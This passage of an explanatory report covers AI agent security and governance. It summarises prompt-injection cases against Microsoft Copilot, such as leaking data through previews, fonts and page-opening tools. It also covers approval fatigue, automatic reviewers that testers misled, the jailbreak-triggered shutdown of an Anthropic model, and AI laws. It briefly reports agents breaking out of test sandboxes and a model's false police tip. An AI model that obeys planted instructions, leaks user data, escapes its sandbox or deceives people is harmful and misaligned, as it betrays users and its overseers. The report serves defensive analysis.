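| Fixed June 2024 | Copilot Chat extension for VS Code | An image in the answer |
| 2025 | Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak) | An image in a less common notation |
| Fixed August 2025 | Copilot Chat on GitHub's website (CamoLeak) | Images that passed through GitHub's own forwarding service |
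| Reported October 2025 | Copilot Chat, probably the VS Code extension | A request for an image that never appeared |
| Fixed March 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A background picture or a font in a preview |
| Published June 2026 | Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise Search (SearchLeak) | An image that loaded while the answer was still arriving |

Most of these cases don't show a new feature undoing an old fix. More than 80 products now have the Copilot name, and fixing one may not protect the others. In CamoLeak and SearchLeak, the researchers bypassed an existing restriction.

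The preview is the clearest case of a new feature reopening an old way to leak data. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026), Rehberger says he noticed in September or October 2025 that Microsoft 365 Copilot could display web-page code as a finished page inside the chat. The preview removed ordinary images, so Microsoft had apparently thought of the old leak. But a web page can also fetch a background picture or a font from an outside server, and the address of that request can carry data, as an image's address can.

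The preview was closed by default, so nothing should have loaded until the user opened it. But instructions in the hostile text made Copilot open it without the user. In one demonstration, the user opened a malicious Word document and typed only "hi there" to Copilot, and the contents of an email went to Rehberger's server. He reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 5 March 2026, 140 days later.

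Microsoft had restricted one way of making the request, but any request to an outside server was dangerous. A broader barrier was the list of sites from which the page could load material. This list differed between Microsoft applications and was looser for fonts than for images. Some entries contained what looked like employees' user names, and Rehberger suspected that individuals had added their own sites. If he was right, these exceptions had weakened the barrier before the new feature arrived.

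The security company Checkmarx made the October 2025 report. Its *Exploiting Markdown Injection in AI agents* describes how Copilot Chat requested an image from an attacker's address and sent a secret key with the request, although no picture appeared on the screen. Microsoft closed the report on 4 November without a fix, saying that the attack needed several unusual actions by the user, did not work reliably and triggered warnings. Microsoft also relied on the user's judgement about which projects to trust, as it had in its reply to Tenable a month earlier. This suggests that the product was probably the VS Code extension that GitHub had repaired in 2024. It is unclear whether that repair had stopped working or had never covered this kind of request.

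### Another tool with the same effect

Late in 2025 Microsoft gave the Copilot in its Edge browser a tool for opening web addresses. A page visit is as useful to an attacker as an image request. Rehberger planted instructions in a file and asked Copilot for a summary. Copilot ended the summary by asking whether the information had been helpful. When the user answered yes, Copilot opened an address containing facts it had stored about the user, which a complete ban on images would not have prevented.

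Microsoft told Rehberger that it had reproduced the attack some months earlier but no longer could. When he tried again shortly before his talk, Copilot consistently blocked the file. He thinks Microsoft had most likely added guardrails and filters on incoming text. If so, the protection is probabilistic and the navigation tool is still there. An administrator who had turned off images to prevent leaks would have no reason to connect that decision with a new tool for opening pages.

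A software bug can also leave a tool available when the settings forbid it. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.4.20* (2026) records such a bug in earlier versions of OpenClaw.

### When approval becomes automatic

An approval requirement can become less effective without any change to the settings if people stop reading the requests. The main figures on this come from vendors. They include Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which examined how people's habits differ with experience, and internal measurements by Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI.

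| Measure | Sample and period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | Claude Code users; Anthropic's August 2026 post gives no sample size or dates | 97% |
| Sessions in which Claude Code runs without any manual approval | Interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025; data to early 2026 | About 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions; over 40% by 750 sessions |
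| Turns that the user interrupts | The same users | 5% at about 10 sessions; about 9% for experienced users |
| Dangerous commands that paid testers refused | 1,053 testers, one dangerous command each; published August 2026 | About 17% early in a session; about 5% after 50 or more requests |
| Requests to leave the sandbox that Codex's automatic reviewer approves | A sample of OpenAI's internal use, March 2026 | 99.1% |

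The 97 per cent figure proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely. But people may also reject a plan because it is a poor way to do the job, even if it is safe.

Anthropic's favourable explanation for the growth in automatic approval is that users supervise the agent differently once they have learned what it does well. New users check each step before it happens, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This would explain why experienced users interrupt almost twice as often.

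That is plausible, but the study compares different kinds of people. To reach 750 sessions between 19 September and the study's publication on 18 February, a user had to average about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Claude Code also required manual approval by default, so some of the increase may come from people discovering an option they already wanted.

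The most common reason for interrupting Claude was to supply technical context or a correction (32 per cent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). A user watching for bad code may well miss a data leak, and interrupting Claude after a leak doesn't bring the data back. The higher interruption rate among experienced users is decent evidence that they still pay attention to their work, but much weaker evidence that they would stop a dangerous command.

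In the experiment with paid testers, which addresses that question more directly, the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the session went on. Habit or fatigue explains this decline. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but that does not explain a change during the session. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6 per cent said they had become less careful over time and 20.6 per cent said they approved requests by default. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) describes a study of more than 11,000 reviews of code written by AI agents. As use continued, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the number of comments on particular lines fell by 22 per cent.

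#### Replacing the person

OpenAI responded to tired reviewers in April 2026 by releasing Auto-review for Codex, in which a second AI agent decides on requests that would otherwise go to the user. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this changes only the reviewer, not the sandbox or its limits.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use:

- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval.
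- 720 would have gone to the user under manual approval.
- The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven.
- After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue. The other three went to a person.

The user therefore saw three requests instead of 720. No setting had given Codex a new tool, but it could act outside its sandbox 713 times without asking anyone.

The 99.1 per cent approval rate in the table comes from requests that users had already approved, so it measures how rarely the reviewer blocks actions that users have allowed. If some of those users approved requests without reading them, the reviewer's matching approvals include careless decisions as well as good ones. To measure safety, OpenAI used artificial cases, in which the reviewer refused 90.3 per cent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3 per cent of prompt injections of the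 main kinds. Actions inside the sandbox never go to the reviewer, and OpenAI's testers sometimes misled it into approving a command.

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial for Team customers, and the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it in isolated environments. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026 and announced the same default for most of its Claude apps in October.

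Some evidence besides the experiment with testers supports the argument that this is better review. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A model graded the harm, and the sample included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data.

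A careful person may still do better than the automated reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly have been between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic wrote that for somebody who checks every action carefully, switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression". It has since strengthened the reviewer, but still advises people to check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

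For most users, automatic review is probably safer than the approvals it replaces. The case for it is weaker when an administrator has required approval because a particular tool is dangerous. The evidence on fatigue comes from people who reviewed dozens of routine requests, while that administrator wanted a person to review a few serious ones.

Whether the change counts as creep depends on how it reaches the customer. Anthropic left the default alone where a user or administrator had already set one, and it promised to email administrators of Enterprise accounts before changing theirs, which gives them a chance to decide. By contrast, in August 2026 OpenAI retired Codex's "untrusted" approval setting, which had asked the user before every change to a file. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the direct replacement as a setting that asks only when the agent wants to leave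 its sandbox. A team that relied on the old setting to inspect each edit loses that check unless it arranges another. OpenAI acted deliberately, but the team's restriction became looser without anyone on the team choosing it.

### Safeguards against unnoticed return

Suppose a company turns off outside images in its assistant after a leak. It could repeat a test after each update, put an expiry date on every exception, record why it made the decision, and name a person who must approve turning the images back on. The evidence is stronger for some of these safeguards than for others.

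Repeated testing has the best support. When Anthropic strengthened auto mode, Apollo Research tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but it missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Suppose the old version missed 120 attacks in 1,000. The new one would catch about 60 of those but miss about 18 of the 880 the old one caught. The total caught would still rise, so only repeating the earlier cases would reveal the 18 new misses.

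What the company tests matters as much as how often. It should test whether any part of the assistant can send a request to an outside server. That test would have caught the background picture, the font and the page-opening tool. A test of only whether Copilot's preview could show an ordinary image would have passed, because Microsoft had removed ordinary images. The company has to run the broader test in every application where the assistant appears, since the list of permitted sites varied between them.

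Logs cannot replace this test. In April 2026, Microsoft's documentation still said that changes to Microsoft 365 Copilot's memory, which was on by default, left no entries in the audit log. Rehberger had shown that a hostile document could plant an instruction in that memory, after which Copilot leaked passwords from later conversations. Microsoft reported the flaw as fixed in December 2025. These examples show that repeated tests can find a restriction that has weakened, but nobody seems to have measured whether companies that repeat their tests have fewer leaks.

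Expiry dates for exceptions are still only a recommendation. The growing number of lasting rules in Claude Code is good evidence of the problem, and Salerno and colleagues advise vendors not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, but neither establishes how long an exception should last. If exceptions lapse every day, employees will face more requests, and the experiment with testers suggests they will read them less carefully. It would probably be better to let a broad exception last a few months and then have somebody review the whole list at once.

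Writing down why a capability was disabled takes little effort, but the benefits are unmeasured. The 2023 browsing case suggests one benefit. Because OpenAI had published its reason for disabling the tool, The Decoder could compare that reason with the announcement of the tool's return and notice what the announcement left out. Records of past use also help. By default, Codex saves transcripts of Auto-review sessions in a folder in the user's home directory, and OpenAI suggests that users have Codex analyse them before changing its permissions.

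The evidence on requiring a particular person's approval is mixed. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* cites research by DORA, a long-running programme on how organisations deliver software. In more than 23,000 survey responses, approval by an outside board was not associated with more stable systems, and it slowed the work. This is a correlation about software changes in general, but it is a reason to choose an approver who knows the tool and the data it can reach. The decision should also be rare, because someone who decides twice a year whether to restore a tool is more likely to think about it than someone who approves fifty commands in a morning.

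That person needs a condition to check, and the best time to write it is when the company disables the tool. For images, the condition could be that no request reaches an unlisted server in a test of every application that includes the assistant. The company could then restore images for a small group first, as OpenAI did with browsing, and be ready to disable them again. OpenAI could have set such a condition in July 2023, perhaps that ChatGPT no longer reproduced a whole article on request. OpenAI would then have had to state in its September announcement whether ChatGPT met that condition.

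## When can a government or the law require a shutdown?

China's government restricted OpenClaw mainly in its role as an employer, and Singapore's government offered advice. The US Commerce Department went much further on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. By that night, Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known time the US has applied export controls to a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models available).

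### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong protections against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) traces the order to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should block. Amazon called officials on the evening of 11 June, and at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government finally gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did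 not explain the threat.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Willison, who was sending Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. He got an error message with an instruction to use an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

### Why a limit on some users became a shutdown for all

The order applied to foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic already blocked users in hostile countries, but a user's location doesn't reveal their nationality. A German engineer in Chicago may connect from the same office as her American colleague. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

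Even a fairly good check would have let many people through. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 million users were foreign nationals and a hurried check caught 99.9 per cent of them. The other 100,000 would still have had access, in breach of the order.

Many people also use a model without an account with its vendor. Their employer builds the model into its own software, and every request arrives under the employer's name. Greenberg Traurig warns that internal tools and autonomous agents can pass on a foreign employee's request in this way. Anthropic would therefore have needed each of these customers to check its own staff and users too. OpenClaw's rules for different senders work because the owner can list the few people involved, but Anthropic had no such list.

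The shutdown affected a product that Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people could use. Companies whose software called Fable 5 had to find those connections and redirect them. Greenberg Traurig advised them to check first whether the replacement model met their policies and their promises to customers. One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, had employees in Canada and sued the government on 23 June.

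### The evidence and Anthropic's objection

The government and Anthropic described the same jailbreak very differently. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that officials had supplied only verbal evidence and that the letter gave no details of their concern. According to the company, the technique essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic had seen the technique find a few minor software flaws that were already known.

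When Anthropic later repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, had reached a similar view. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask.

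If other models can do the same thing, withdrawing Fable 5 does little to stop attackers, and everyone else loses a great deal. The best argument for the order is that a small gap in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones. An administration official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, so a more serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could have exposed abilities that attackers could not get elsewhere. That risk would justify a short pause to investigate, but it is a weaker justification for an order that didn't tell the company what it had to fix.

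Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision at a congressional hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. When a member of Congress asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he referred to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before and after the shutdown and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government has not published what CAISI had concluded by 12 June.

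Anthropic complied with the order but objected to the standard behind it. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to some narrow jailbreak, so a government that treated each jailbreak as grounds for withdrawal would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

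### Did the government have the power?

The department used an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect. Such a letter involves no public consultation, and Kessler said it doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. Other agencies had not reviewed this one.

The letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other concerns exports that could reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the reported cyber abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about those services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to restrict every foreign person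 in the world.

A more basic legal question is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against:

1. Inside the United States, the rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's country.
2. In 2016 the export control bureau explained that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release, because it reveals nothing about how the technology works.
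3. A Fable 5 user sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's code or its weights (the numbers it learned in training).

The department could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay points out that a similar argument fails for ordinary software. An engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules don't treat giving that program to a foreign national in the United States as an export.

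Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might count as technology. But that argument covers only dangerous answers. To justify blocking all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't stop those answers, which was in dispute.

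Mayer Brown adds that the bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't reach that far. On balance the critics have the better argument, but no court has ruled on the question. Legion LegalTech dropped its case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

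The power therefore remains available, at least as a threat. Kessler told the hearing that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's distribution if they don't follow the voluntary process in a presidential order of 2 June. That process lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Republican, also questioned the bureau's approach.

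### How access returned

On 26 June the department allowed a list of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and those of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed off. This partial return was practical because Anthropic could check each organisation on a short list, but not every member of the public.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. In a letter seen by Reuters and cited by DW, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick attributed the decision to commitments by Anthropic, including one to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks quickly.

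The technical change was much smaller than the shutdown. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Most users lost access for little benefit if Anthropic could have built the classifier in two weeks while Fable 5 stayed on, though two weeks of exposure would have been hard to accept if the jailbreak had been as serious as Sacks said.

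Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed a way to score jailbreaks. The score would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The comparison with existing tools is useful because CVSS scores for software flaws leave it out. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored very low on that comparison. But the proposal would apply to the companies that wrote it, so a government would need its own tests before relying on their scores.

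### A shutdown power before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would give the government a permanent power to order AI slowdowns and shutdowns, replacing improvised orders. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Developers would report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could then order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting other officials.

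Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have applied to that breach. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and it excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

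### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, includes legal duties to disable or suspend AI systems, but the EU has postponed the ones that would affect most companies. The postponed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. An agent that sorts job applications is likely to be high-risk, while one that summarises its owner's email usually isn't. The Act calls the vendor a provider.

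| Provision | Who acts | What it requires or allows | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26 | Deployer of a high-risk system | Suspend its use, and inform the provider and the authorities, if normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | From 2 December 2027; from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
| Article 20 | Provider of a high-risk system | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the Act's rules | The same dates |
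| Article 93 | European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 5, as amended | Providers and deployers | Not supply or use systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |

The postponed duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July according to the National Law Review, moved them to two new dates, which the leasing industry federation Leaseurope lists. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same law expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Act comes closest to outlawing a single capability in the new Article 5 bans, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS describes.

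Suppose that in 2028 an agent that sorts job applications starts emailing private details to the wrong people. The provider could probably comply with Article 20 by removing the email tool, if that fixed the fault, but Article 26 requires the employer to suspend the whole system. Neither duty applies until December 2027, although data protection law may already require an employer to stop such a leak.

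The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, apply now. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can also request that a provider limit one tool, for example, or withdraw the whole model from the European market. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

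### The planned investigations

The Commission may soon use these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins during the summer. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

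*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The European Commission confirmed only that it was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and it has not announced any order to restrict a model.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the EU AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so several lawyers argue that the Commission has no authority over the break-ins, which happened during testing.

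But the exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real organisations. This is of limited help to the Commission, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic were trying to keep their agents inside one. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument is stronger if the company already sells the model or a closely related one, because its duty to assess the model's risks has then begun.

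Even if the Commission wins this argument, the strongest action it can take is to withdraw a model from the European market. That would punish the company and cut off its customers, but it wouldn't stop staff in California from running an unreleased model with internet access. To prevent that, the Commission would need the company to change how it tests, perhaps through a binding commitment in exchange for ending the investigation.

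### What state incident reports give regulators

Three American states require large developers to report serious incidents. The duty is binding, but it gives regulators information and not a switch.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't authorise the office to disable a model or any of its tools.

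The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to undermine the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and does so outside a test designed to provoke this. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police would almost certainly not qualify. The Hugging Face breach might not either, since nobody was hurt and it began in a test of hacking ability.

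New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. As in California, a report alone doesn't allow the regulator to turn off a tool.

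The deadlines also depend on the developer noticing the incident. A 72-hour limit that starts at discovery would not have helped Anthropic find its January break-in sooner, but an auditor checking the company's monitoring might have.

Congress could still displace some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast describes a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would bar states from adding new duties on audits and incident reports. Under a revision that one of its sponsors summarized in November, the bill would instead keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rules, but the sponsors had not yet published the text.

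### The White House accord

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

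The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before the standards are due. A promise to hire an auditor also doesn't give the auditor or the government the right to stop anything. But auditors could answer questions the companies' public statements leave open, such as who may halt a training run and whether the halt works when ordered. Whether they do will depend on the standards and on how much the companies let them publish.

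### Official advice on who may deactivate an agent

The AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to decide who can stop a system. They will have to assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and providers will have to build in a stop button or something similar. These duties are among those postponed to 2027 and 2028. Until then, most organisations have only voluntary guidance.

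The *AI Risk Management Framework*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2023, recommends that organisations have a way to override, disengage or deactivate an AI system whose results don't match its intended use, and assign this responsibility to people who understand it. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI adds that organisations should set criteria for deactivation in advance and review them regularly.

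Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which IMDA published in January 2026, advises organisations first to limit the tools and data each agent can use, and then to prepare procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline. It also divides responsibility among senior decision-makers, product teams, security staff and users. The framework is more useful than NIST's advice for choosing which tool to turn off, because NIST mostly treats the system as a whole.

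Neither framework specifies who in a particular company should have the authority to switch off an agent. NIST's condition that people understand their responsibility is still a good test. A company can ask the person on duty to stop a harmless agent, time how long it takes, and compare that with how long OpenAI took in September.

NIST's supplement also recommends a plan for telling people why a system is off, what they can use instead and whom to contact. That advice also applies when the order to shut down comes from outside the organization. On 12 June, the shutdown of Fable 5 came only a few hours after the letter, which most customers presumably didn't know about. A deployer that had already tested its agents on Opus 4.8 could have switched to it that evening.
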